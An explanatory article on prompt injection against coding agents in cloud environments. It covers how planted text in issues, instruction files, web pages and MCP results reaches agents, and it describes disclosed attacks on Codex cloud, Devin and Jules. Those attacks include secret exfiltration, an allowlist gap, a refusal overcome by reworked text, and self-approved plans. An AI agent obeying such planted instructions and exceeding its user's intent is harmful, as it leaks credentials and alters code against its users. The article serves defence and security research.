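# Prompt injection against coding agents in cloud development environments

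## What is a cloud coding agent, and what is prompt injection?

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works on software through tools. It reads files, runs commands and changes code until it has finished a task. Many of these agents now run in the cloud, on a provider's computers instead of the programmer's own. Some of the text they read as they work was written by strangers. Prompt injection is the use of such text to make the agent do something its user never asked for. It is a security problem because the agent also has a command line, credentials and the ability to change a program that other people will run.

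Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. A *repository* is a project's folder of code and the record of its past changes. An *issue* is a post in the repository where someone reports a bug or requests a feature, and on most public repositories anyone with an account can write one. To change the code, a person edits a *branch*, which is a parallel version, and then opens a *pull request* to show the project's maintainers the changed lines and ask them to merge those lines into the main version. An *automated workflow* is a script that the platform runs when something happens in the repository. For example, a new pull request may start the tests, and a merge may publish a release. GitHub's service for running these workflows is GitHub Actions.

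Software that does this work needs credentials. A *token* is a string of characters that lets a program act on a repository or service, and platforms often create one automatically for a single run. (The fragments of text that a language model processes are also called tokens, but they are unrelated.) A *secret* is any confidential value in the environment, such as a token, a password, or the key to a company's cloud account. Anyone who copies a secret can usually do whatever it permits, from any computer, until the owner cancels it.

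### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains the harness of the company's coding agent, Codex, piece by piece. Other coding agents follow the same general pattern.

The harness begins by assembling the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, the context is a list containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Messages carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give their content.

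The model replies to this list with either a final message or a request for a *tool call*, which is structured text that specifies a tool and how to use it, such as using the command line to display a certain file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the request and the output to the list, and sends the whole list back. The file's contents are now part of the context, and the model's next request can depend on them. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

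Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest tool result. Text returned by the third tool call is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the prompt has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with a condensed version. The harness adds a tool's output regardless of who wrote it, so if the tool fetches an issue written by a stranger, the stranger's text ends up in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

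The harness also enforces any limits on the agent's actions, often with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a command can reach. These limits may not cover every tool the agent uses. Users may connect *MCP servers*, programs that supply extra tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. An MCP server has to enforce its own restrictions.

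### Three places where the agent runs

A *cloud development environment* is a container or virtual machine, in effect a rented computer, that a provider hosts for editing, building and testing code. Agents work in these environments in three ways, and the main differences for security are who starts the run and whether anybody is watching.

In an *interactive workspace*, such as GitHub Codespaces, the developer is present and can, at least in principle, notice an odd command and stop it. The technical guide *Codex CLI in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) describes each codespace as a full Linux virtual machine that the user can throw away after a session. Secrets the developer has stored with GitHub are available there as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can look up. The developer connects an editor to the machine and works with GitHub's assistant, Copilot,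 in its agent mode. The documentation of VS Code, the Microsoft editor that most codespace users see, describes this as interactive work that needs the developer's active participation.

A *task agent* gets an assignment, works unattended and returns a proposed change. OpenAI's version is Codex Cloud, which was relaunched on September 30, 2026. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) promised reusable environments and agents that keep working after the user closes the laptop. Tasks run on computers that OpenAI manages (OpenAI, *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*). A slightly older page, OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, describes how a single task runs. The service prepares a container with the repository's code, runs the owner's setup scripts, and then applies the network settings. The agent runs terminal commands in a loop, writing and testing code. At the end, the user gets an answer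 and a list of the changed lines, which they can turn into a pull request.

GitHub's equivalent is Copilot cloud agent. GitHub previously called it Copilot coding agent, according to the third-party guide *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, and older security write-ups use that name. A user can assign an issue to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each session is limited to one repository, one branch, at most one pull request, and 59 minutes. Anthropic launched its version as Claude Code on the web and now documents it as cloud sessions of Claude Code. Anthropic explains that a session copies the repository to a cloud machine, keeps running when the user's own computer is off, and pushes its changes to a branch. Google built a similar task agent called Jules, and the startup Cognition built one called Devin.

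A *pipeline agent* runs automatically in response to an event, such as someone filing an issue for the agent to label or answer. The repository's owner sets this up in advance by writing a workflow that includes the agent. OpenAI offers a Codex GitHub Action for adding Codex to such workflows. The person who files the issue may both start the run and supply the text that the agent reads, possibly when no maintainer is watching.

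An agent's group depends on how people use it, so the same product can move between groups. When a person hands Copilot cloud agent a task, it is not a pipeline agent, even though it runs on GitHub Actions machines. But users can also set up automations that start it on a schedule or when someone opens an issue, and then it is effectively a pipeline agent. Claude Code has an optional auto-fix feature with a similar effect. When the feature is on, a cloud session watches a pull request. Anthropic says that Claude then looks into failed tests and reviewers' comments, and pushes a change when the right fix is obvious.

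### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Developers had begun to build applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 by writing a fixed instruction, such as to translate a text into French, and adding the user's text after it. If the user's text contained another instruction, the model would often follow that instead. The company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. The programmer Simon Willison came up with the name independently in September and made it popular. He chose it because the attack resembled SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

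Those early cases were *direct* injection, in which the attacker types into the application to override the developer's instructions. In *indirect* injection, the attacker leaves text somewhere that the system later reads while working for someone else. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against several systems, including GPT-4. A common example is a job applicant whose CV contains a line, invisible to the recruiter, that tells the screening software to approve the candidate.

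Coding agents are mainly at risk from indirect prompt injection, because the person giving them tasks is normally their rightful user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that injection can occur when Codex processes untrusted content such as a web page or a software package's README file (its introductory notes), and that the description of a GitHub issue might contain hidden instructions. *Untrusted text* here means any text in the agent's context written by someone the user has not authorised to instruct the agent.

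### A harmless example

Suppose a small calendar program has a public repository. A stranger opens an issue asking for a dark theme, and adds at the bottom that any AI agent working on the request should answer in verse. A maintainer likes the idea, does not read to the end, and assigns the issue to a task agent.

The harness builds the context, and with Copilot cloud agent this includes the text of the issue from the start. GitHub's *Application card* explains that the service combines the task from an issue with other relevant information to form the prompt. With another product, the maintainer might type a request to deal with the issue, and the agent would fetch it with its first tool call. Either way, the line about verse is now in the context. The model then issues tool calls to read the stylesheet, add a set of dark colours and run the tests, and the harness carries out each one in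 turn. Finally, the model writes its closing message, which the maintainer will read as the pull request description and which will rhyme if the injection has worked.

No software malfunctioned. The harness ran only commands it was supposed to allow, and the stranger only filed an issue, which is a normal use of the site. If the extra line had contained an instruction to change the release script, or to put a secret where outsiders could see it, it would have reached the model in the same way. Whether the agent could carry it out would depend on which tools it had and whether the harness or the sandbox blocked the action.

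The result is also uncertain. The model may ignore the line or mention it to the maintainer as suspicious, and the same model can respond differently from one run to the next. Researchers therefore run many trials and report an *attack success rate*, the share of injection attempts in which the agent performed the injected action.

A coding agent can't do its job if it disregards all instructions in text written by strangers, because the request for a dark theme is such an instruction. The maintainer wanted the agent to follow that sentence of the issue and not the other. Nothing in the text marks which is which, and a person would tell them apart by knowing what maintainers generally want. A program that summarises CVs never has a good reason to obey one, but a coding agent often has good reason to follow what it reads, because issues, review comments and setup notes consist largely of legitimate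 directions about what to do next.

### Why the model has no firm boundary, and databases do

Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a customer by name, and a careless programmer builds the query by pasting whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. An attacker can then type characters that end the name and begin a new command, which the database will run. This attack, called SQL injection, looks on the surface like the calendar example, because in both cases the machine treats data that somebody supplied as an instruction.

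The standard fix is the parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and passes the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure without using the text, so it treats whatever goes in the slot only as a name to search for.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the SQL fix worked because databases already handle commands and data differently. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and an instruction is just more text that affects the prediction.

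The roles in Codex's list do not strictly separate instructions from data. The harness records which item came from the developer and which from a tool, but the service converts the list into a single sequence before the model processes it, and the role labels become more text in that sequence. Training makes it likely, to some degree, that the model will follow text under a high-priority label over text under a low-priority one, whereas a parameterised query keeps instructions and data separate for every input. David C makes the same point about current research defences, such as training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or marking the data as data. These defences add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. They can still be worth using, and David C recommends some of them for making attacks harder.

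David C writes that prompt injection may well never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be", and the NCSC had raised a similar possibility in 2023. David C does not prove that the problem is insoluble, and a model built in some other way might keep instructions apart from data. For present models, the argument does rule out a vendor fix that would let a coding agent read anything safely. It does not establish how low the success rate of attacks can go, which has to be measured.

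David C suggests a different comparison, the *confused deputy*, an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower ones tricks into acting for them. In the calendar case, the stranger cannot write to the repository, so they get the agent, which can, to do it for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because that check would depend on the model reading the text correctly. The practical advice is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction and to use ordinary software to limit the consequences. Vendors of coding agents do this largely by restricting network access and credentials.

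The history of SQL injection is a reason to act early on prompt injection. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their applications, and prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent it.

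### What prompt injection is not

People often confuse prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, in which someone gets a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to help with a weapon. Willison has insisted on keeping the terms apart. A jailbreak is usually an attack by the user on the company that made the model, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect injection. The injected request may also be one that no safety rule forbids, such as writing verse or editing a release script, which is harmless when the maintainer wants it edited. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't automatically make it good at resisting injection, though an attacker may use jailbreaking and injection together.

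Ordinary malicious code runs without a model, whereas injected text does nothing until a model acts on it. If a project installs a package with a hidden password stealer, the stealer runs whether a human or an agent typed the install command. OpenAI lists malware and prompt injection as separate risks of giving Codex internet access. An attack can combine the two, for example when text in an issue leads an agent to install a harmful package. A scanner with a record of that package may catch it, but it isn't designed to detect malicious instructions written in plain English.

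The hardest distinction to draw is between injection and the agent's own mistakes. GitHub warns that Copilot cloud agent may produce code that appears valid but is not, or that does not reflect what the developer intended. If the agent in the calendar example deleted the light theme while adding the dark one, that would be a mistake, however much damage it did. A reasonable test is whether the agent would have done the same without the stranger's extra text. In a laboratory, researchers can run the task both ways. After a real incident, investigators may have only a log. If the agent ran a dangerous command from a package's setup notes, they may be unable to tell from the log whether whoever wrote the notes was malicious or careless.

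## How does outside text reach the agent and become an action?

In the calendar example, the stranger's line about verse arrived in an issue. An agent adding a dark theme would probably also read the project's README, a colour library's manual, a web page on readable contrast, and a file in the repository with code-formatting instructions for agents. Different people control each of these sources, and any of them could have put the line in the source they control.

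### Who writes the text, and whose agent reads it

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, sort the text on GitHub by who writes it and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write its README, and the agents that read it mostly belong to visitors, such as a programmer adding the library to another program. An attack in a README therefore targets the project's own users, and requires either a malicious maintainer or an intruder with access to a maintainer's account. Outsiders write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' agents read them. Nakibly and Babo expect most attacks to come through these.

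Text also reaches agents from outside GitHub. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through shared instruction files, web pages and connected services. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | Does a person see the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | On most public repositories, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents | Not always. GitHub's page omits some of the raw text |
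| Pull requests | Anyone who proposes a change | The maintainers' agents, especially those that review code or run tests | Mostly, for the changed lines. The description can contain hidden text |
| READMEs and dependency documentation | The maintainers of that project | The agents of visitors and users | Not always. Some documentation sites allow ways of hiding text that GitHub blocks |
| Instruction files in the repository | The maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and the authors of files copied from elsewhere | Any agent working in the repository | Yes, apart from invisible characters, if anyone opens the file |
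| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Any agent that can browse | Not always. A page can contain text too small to notice, or text that browsers do not display |
| Results from MCP servers | It depends on the service: for some error trackers, anyone with a public key; for a project board, anyone with access to the project | The agents of developers who have connected the service | Often nobody looks, and the service's own page may omit text that the agent receives |

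The differences in the last column come from formatting. GitHub stores an issue as raw text with formatting marks, and some of that text, including comments in the markup, is dropped when GitHub converts it into a page. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also includes characters with no visible shape. Most agents receive the raw text, as Nakibly and Babo point out, so a maintainer can read the whole page and still miss text that the agent will read.

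Hidden text isn't suspicious in itself. Most of the hidden text Nakibly and Babo found was notes to human editors, disabled passages, and markers left by other software. An attacker also doesn't have to hide anything, since the line about verse was in plain view.

Instruction files are unusual because the agent is supposed to obey them. They include rule files, which set out a project's conventions, and *skills*, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Some harnesses load these files automatically, and many developers copy them from strangers to make an agent work better. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing a skill requires only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. They cite a scan of 3,984 public skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems, including ordinary malware as well as injection, in 13.4% of them.

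Liu and colleagues also tested this route by giving two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, an ordinary programming task in a project with a tampered rule file and recording which commands the assistants ran. Across 314 attack texts, the success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models dated from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models resist such attacks. The results do show that a file developers add for convenience can lead an assistant to run commands nobody asked for.

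Almost anything the harness adds to the context can carry an instruction. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in the coding editor Windsurf, which added file names to the prompt. An instruction in a file name was enough to make the agent leak data. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, hidden instructions in a web page could lead the agent to run commands on the developer's machine without approval.

### Two disclosures about connected services

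Results from MCP servers are easy to overlook because the developer chose the service and thinks of its output as their own data. In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running programs. Sentry accepts a report from anyone who has a project's public key. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* explains that this key is publicly visible in website code by design. Tenet sent false reports containing advice that looked like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report through the MCP server and followed the advice, using the developer's privileges.

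Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says Tenet confirmed the technique against more than 100 real targets. The agents followed the planted advice even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept a false report. Some of them may never have connected an agent to Sentry, so the number at risk could be much smaller. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the subject because it specialises in securing AI agents. Still, the test was realistic in that the developer's request was ordinary and nobody had to click a link or install anything first.

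Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem and added a filter for one string, but it declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". The Next Web treats this as a refusal to take responsibility, but Sentry has a point, because reports about a website's errors have to come from its visitors' browsers, and a good forgery contains nothing that distinguishes it from a real report. Anyone could always send reports to Sentry, but now a coding agent that could run commands was reading them and treating them as advice from a trusted tool.

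A similar disclosure about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects, came the following month. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes hidden text in a pull request that a reviewer's agent reads. The text could steer the agent into using the reviewer's permissions to open sensitive data. Microsoft had some protection against planted text but had applied it unevenly.

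The two cases differ in who the attacker could be. Anybody who visits a website can find its Sentry key. Companies often keep their Azure DevOps projects private, so whoever writes the pull request may be a colleague, a contractor, or someone using a stolen account. Such a person already has some access, but the reviewer has more, which makes the attack worthwhile.

### The confused deputy

The attackers in these cases started with little access. A Sentry key can only submit reports, and someone who opens a pull request can only propose a change. But the agents could read private files, run commands and open whatever the developer could open. The attackers never gained those permissions themselves but got the agents to use them. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described.

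Ordinary security checks miss the deception because they test only whether the agent is authorised. When an agent requests a file with a valid token, the service confirms that the token permits the request. Tenet calls this the "Authorised Intent Chain". The developer's software is allowed to take every step, so firewalls and malware detectors find nothing unusual. SC Media suggests asking whether each tool that can change something verifies that the user requested the action, or only that the agent is allowed to call the tool. A tool that checks only the agent's authorisation will also carry out injected requests.

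The wording of the text does not show whether it is an attack, either. Nakibly and Babo give the example of a project that tells its own triage agent, which sorts new issues, to skip an issue. This is configuration, whereas an outsider telling the same agent to skip a security check is an attack. They therefore class hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the interests of whoever runs it. A researcher can apply this definition after looking up who wrote what, but a model reading an issue usually has less evidence, and the attacker may have written some of it, such as a claim to be the maintainer.

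The attacker also benefits from the agent's ability to adapt. Malware follows a script and may fail on a machine its author didn't expect. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the injected text told the assistant to look for cloud credentials. The assistant first searched the whole disk, found this too slow, and narrowed the search to the user's own folder. The attacker didn't need to know where the credentials were. More capable agents are more useful to an attacker in this respect, though they may also be better at noticing that something is wrong.

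Limits on an agent's permissions work even when the model is completely fooled, because the attacker can use only the permissions the agent has. If the calendar project's agent holds a token that can read the code but not change it, the repository will reject the agent's changes no matter what an attacker writes in an issue.

### Four kinds of harm

Microsoft (2026) explains in a post on the misuse of agents' tools that an injection can distort the output of a program that summarises text, but can trigger an action when the target is an agent. With a coding agent, the consequences are of four kinds: secrets or code leave the environment, the agent proposes harmful code, it gives a false verdict or label, or it uses its privileges to do what someone else wants. Nakibly and Babo told their classifier to look for GitHub-specific goals that correspond closely to these: stealing secrets, inserting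 a backdoor (a concealed way into a program), approving a malicious pull request, and running commands in a build pipeline.

The most familiar result is theft, in which the agent reads a token or private source code and puts it where the attacker can collect it. The owner can cancel a stolen token but cannot take back copied source code. Microsoft (2026) warned that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets while the agent was processing issues, pull request descriptions and comments.

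Harmful code is a danger specific to coding agents because their job is to change programs. Injected text might lead the calendar project's agent to weaken a password check while it adds the dark theme. The change then waits in a pull request, where a careful reviewer can reject it, though a hurried reviewer may miss it. Removing the agent's command-line access doesn't eliminate this danger. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed by having the assistant write harmful operations into source files that developers would later run during normal work.

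Prompt injection can make agents that evaluate code or reports give false verdicts. A review agent might approve a dangerous change, or a triage agent might mark a report of a security hole as a duplicate. Such a verdict may decide what happens next, even though it is only text and so looks like the milder case on Microsoft's contrast. If a workflow merges every pull request that the agent approves, a false approval has the same effect as permission to change the code. False verdicts are also hard to spot afterwards, because a wrong label looks much like an honest misjudgement.

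The remaining harms are other actions the user never wanted, which the agent can take with the access it has. It might delete a branch, publish a release, post messages in the maintainer's name, or use computing time the owner pays for. In tests on developers' machines, Liu and colleagues saw assistants create user accounts, change login settings and schedule programs to run later. Such actions may also lead to one of the other harms. For example, an attacker could use a new account to come back for the data.

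### The lethal trifecta

Data theft has a simpler structure than the other harms, and there is a well-known rule for preventing it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, and external communication lets the agent send the private data to the attacker.

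The three capabilities can come from different tools. A developer might connect one MCP server that reads company documents and another that fetches web pages, each harmless alone. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging this kind of mixing. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities. GitHub's own MCP server could read public issues, which an attacker may have written, read private repositories, and open pull requests that carried private data out. The agent doesn't have to use all three capabilities at once. A stranger's instruction may take effect many steps after the agent reads it, when the agent first opens something private.

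A demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, which Willison also wrote up, shows the parts working together in Google's coding editor Antigravity. An online software integration guide, the untrusted content, contained instructions in type one pixel high. Antigravity read the guide, gathered private data, including credentials and code, from the developer's workspace, and sent it out by visiting a malicious website with its built-in browser.

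Removing any one part stops the theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak, even if it follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that reads only trusted text never receives those instructions. An agent that can't send data out may collect every secret in the environment, but it can't pass them to the attacker. The rule's main advantage over a filter is that it works even when the model doesn't detect the attack. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through.

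Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this sort of theft since April 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route by which the data left. Blocking one known route is easier than blocking all of them. An agent can send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. If a coding agent's normal work lets it comment on public issues or open pull requests in public repositories, it can also publish a secret there without contacting an unfamiliar server. Turning off the agent's internet access, in the usual sense, may therefore still let data leave through GitHub.

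To produce harmful code or a false verdict, an agent only has to read untrusted text and have the power to write code or set a label. Suppose the calendar project's agent runs in a container with no secrets and no network access, and the harness collects its changes at the end. The injected text can still get the weakened password check into those changes, and the harness will deliver them to the maintainer as the finished work. Similarly, a triage agent needs no private data to mislabel a security report. Many errands, such as deleting a branch, require permission for the action but no secret or channel to the attacker.

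Harmful code can also make the theft possible later. Once the maintainer has merged it, the program may run on a server with customer data and a normal internet connection, outside every restriction that applied to the agent. The theft then doesn't require the trifecta, which was absent from the agent's session, because the program can steal the data without a model following the attacker's instructions.

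Keeping out untrusted text is the only one of the three removals that would deal with all four harms, but it would also hamper a coding agent the most. The maintainer who wanted a dark theme, for example, had to let the agent read a stranger's request. Vendors can restrict private data and outbound access without making the agent useless, but they then need another safeguard, such as human review of the changes, for the remaining harms.

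### Cloud and laptop

On a laptop, an agent normally works with the developer's own privileges unless a sandbox restricts it. It may be able to reach the keys to other servers, the credentials of a company cloud account, and the code of every project the developer has worked on. In tests by Liu and colleagues, steered assistants searched for such keys and credentials. They also made lasting changes to the machine, which matter because a developer may use the same laptop for years. Liu and colleagues describe another weakness of local tools, in which injected text could make GitHub Copilot edit its own approval settings, after which commands ran without the developer's consent.

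A hosted environment removes much of this. The container holds the repository for the task and whatever the owner has added, but not the developer's personal files or other projects. It is also isolated from the devices on a home or office network. When the provider deletes the machine after the session, any account or scheduled program the attacker set up on it is deleted too.

Deleting the container doesn't undo effects outside it. A stolen token still works, and a harmful branch remains on GitHub. Deletion also protects less when parts of an environment carry over from one task to the next, as they may in the reusable environments that Codex Cloud now offers.

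Hosting adds risks of its own. An agent that submits pull requests needs write access to the repository, so its container may hold a token for this purpose even if it holds no personal files. Nakibly and Babo note that GitHub agents of every class they studied commonly receive one. The owner may also have added other secrets so that the tests can run. To an attacker who wants to alter the software a company ships, a token for the right repository may be more useful than everything else on a developer's laptop. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet's attack worked in automated cloud pipelines as well as on laptops.

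A developer using a task agent usually sees only the result. At a laptop, or in an interactive workspace such as a codespace, the developer might see the agent open a credentials file when it is supposed to be choosing colours. Reviewing a task agent's pull request can catch harmful code, but it happens too late to stop the agent from sending out a secret. This difference is shrinking because developers increasingly let local agents run without approving each step. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which removes most approval requests, the default in Claude Code on several plans.

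The largest difference between attacking an agent on a laptop and one in the cloud may be who can start the run. An attacker who targets a laptop has to wait until the developer asks the agent to read the page or error report containing the injected text. Many agents on GitHub start when somebody opens an issue, which any account can do. The attacker can therefore choose when the agent runs and file another issue if the first one fails. Even an attack that works one time in fifty seriously threatens a repository whose agent answers every issue.

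## What have disclosures about hosted workspaces and task agents shown?

Most of what the public knows about attacks on hosted agents comes from security researchers. They attack an agent running on their own account, report the flaw to the vendor, and publish after the vendor has fixed it or has had several months to do so. Johann Rehberger published the largest batch in August 2025, in a series on the blog Embrace The Red. The blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) explains that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, and that Rehberger published others because the vendors had stopped answering. Its *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, seven of which concern Codex cloud, Devin and Jules. Vendors have since changed the models in these products, so the posts are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could fool the agents today. They are more useful as a record of what the vendors had built around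 the model and how they responded to reports of flaws.

Rehberger describes the attacks with a pattern called the AI Kill Chain, in which a prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy and the harness then runs the agent's tools automatically. Unlike the lethal trifecta, this pattern doesn't require private data, so it also covers attacks that trick an agent into running a harmful program.

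### Codex cloud and the 71 domains

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). In early June, the company let users turn access on but left it off by default. Those who turned it on could allow every website, name particular domains, or choose a preset allowlist called "Common dependencies". The preset contained 71 domains from which programmers commonly download software packages.

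Rehberger searched the allowlist for a domain on which anyone could run a server, and found azure.com. Any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, can rent a machine and give it an address that ends in azure.com. The allowlist did not distinguish such machines from Microsoft's own.

Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger asked Codex to investigate a GitHub issue containing planted instructions. Codex followed them, downloading and running a program that connected to the rented machine. This gave Rehberger remote control of the container, including its source code, environment variables and computing power. The container may have held fewer credentials than a developer's laptop would, since OpenAI documents that Codex cloud removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Codex also opened its closing summary with "Heyo, I'm Copirate",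 because it had obeyed a GitHub Copilot instruction file that Rehberger had forgotten was in the repository.

The failed assumption was that everything under a domain belongs to the domain's owner. An attacker needs only one domain on a preset allowlist where the public can rent space, however carefully the vendor chose the other seventy. OpenAI's list includes both microsoft.com and packages.microsoft.com, a specific download site. If the microsoft.com entry allows every subdomain, as the azure.com entry did, the packages.microsoft.com entry is redundant.

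PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) points out that presets have a further weakness, because attackers know many users will have chosen the same list and so have reason to look for gaps in it. Like OpenAI, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has this problem. It offers a similar preset for its agent Kiro, and that list includes both azure.com and amazonaws.com.

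Rehberger reported the finding on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. OpenAI has not visibly changed the list since. Its documentation page still has 71 entries, including azure.com, and so does a newer Chinese edition, *智能体互联网访问*. PromptArmor wrote in May 2026 that Rehberger's attack chain "remains viable today". The published list supports this only for network access. It doesn't show whether a current model would follow the planted text, and PromptArmor does not describe a new test.

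In OpenAI's defence, users have to turn internet access on themselves, past a plain warning about prompt injection, and can write a narrower list than the preset. Willison called the arrangement sensible when it came out, and Rehberger also praised the default and the custom lists. Yet OpenAI has closed a very similar gap in ChatGPT, according to Rehberger's slides for a December 2025 talk. ChatGPT would load images only from approved domains, but one of these was windows.net, where anyone can rent storage. Perhaps the company saw ChatGPT's list as a protection it owed to every user, and the Codex preset as a convenience that users choose at their own risk. But a user who picks a preset labelled "Common dependencies" might reasonably think that someone has checked it for such gaps.

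### Devin

Unlike Codex, which had a network boundary with a gap in it, Cognition's task agent Devin had no boundary by default. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access in April 2025 and found that Devin could use a command line and a web browser with unrestricted internet access. Customers could store secrets with Cognition, and Devin received them as environment variables while it worked.

In the first test, an issue mentioned a support tool on an outside website. Devin went to the site, downloaded the program and tried to run it. The operating system refused because the file lacked permission to run, so Devin changed the permission and then ran it successfully. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* reports that agents in general tend to click links, and that attacks often worked on the first attempt once the agent had reached the attacker's page.

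The second post, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, describes how secrets could leave through the command line, the browser, and images that Devin's chat window loaded from outside addresses. In one test, Devin pasted access tokens for Slack and for Jira, a project tracker, into a stranger's website. Link previews can also leak data, because chat programs often fetch the linked page to show a preview, and that request can carry data to whoever runs the page. Before Rehberger tried this route, Cognition had apparently closed it by switching off previews for links that Devin posts in Slack.

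The third test used a tool that exposed a program on Devin's machine to the public internet. Cognition meant it for customers who wanted to try out a website Devin was building. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* recounts that Devin at first refused the planted request to publish the machine's files, but complied after Rehberger reworked the attack. The tool's description included an instruction to the model to make sure that published programs did not reach other services on the machine, but Rehberger saw no firewall rule or approval step behind it, so the model's refusal was the only barrier.

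Rehberger reported all of this to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days, then left questions about fixes unanswered for more than 120 days, and Rehberger published. The advice to Cognition had been to:

- block outbound connections by default;
- have users approve sensitive actions somewhere other than the chat, which the model can influence;
- warn customers that an injection could expose any secret on the machine;
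- tell customers not to connect Devin to a company's private network;
- watch for visits to untrusted sites and for downloaded programs.

Cognition has not published a date for a fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was one or how long it took. In an undated rating, *Devin Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI reports that Devin's documented default configuration does not screen for injected text or require approval for actions, and leaves the command line and browser open as ways out. The rating relies partly on earlier attack research and on documentation, so it is weak evidence of how Devin behaves now.

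### Jules

Google designed Jules to propose a plan and get the user's approval before changing anything. Worker agents then carried out the plan. Rehberger thought this was a good design because it could show the user every website Jules planned to visit.

Jules could do too much before, after and without the approval. The main agent, which wrote the plan, could read files and open web pages before anyone approved the plan. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes a test in which an issue led this agent to read a source file and send the whole file to an outside server before Jules had a plan to show. The data left through Jules's tool for reading websites, because requesting a page sends information to the server in the requested address.

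Jules also approved its own plan if the user did nothing for a short time, at first half a minute or less and later two minutes. It proposed a plan only at the start of a session, so any tasks the user added later ran without one. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* describes an attack in which the plan visibly contained the malicious actions, Jules approved it when the time ran out, and a worker agent installed a program that gave Rehberger control of the machine. Jules, like Devin, had unrestricted outbound access.

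In the third case, Rehberger hid instructions in an issue using invisible Unicode characters. Jules, which runs on Google's Gemini models, followed them by adding an extra function, then compiled and ran the code. Rehberger repeated part of the test on 15 August 2025 with a newer feature that let users start Jules by labeling an issue. Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters, into the task, so the user couldn't see the hidden instructions there either. But the extra function appeared in the plan when the user expanded its steps, so a careful reader could still have caught the attack.

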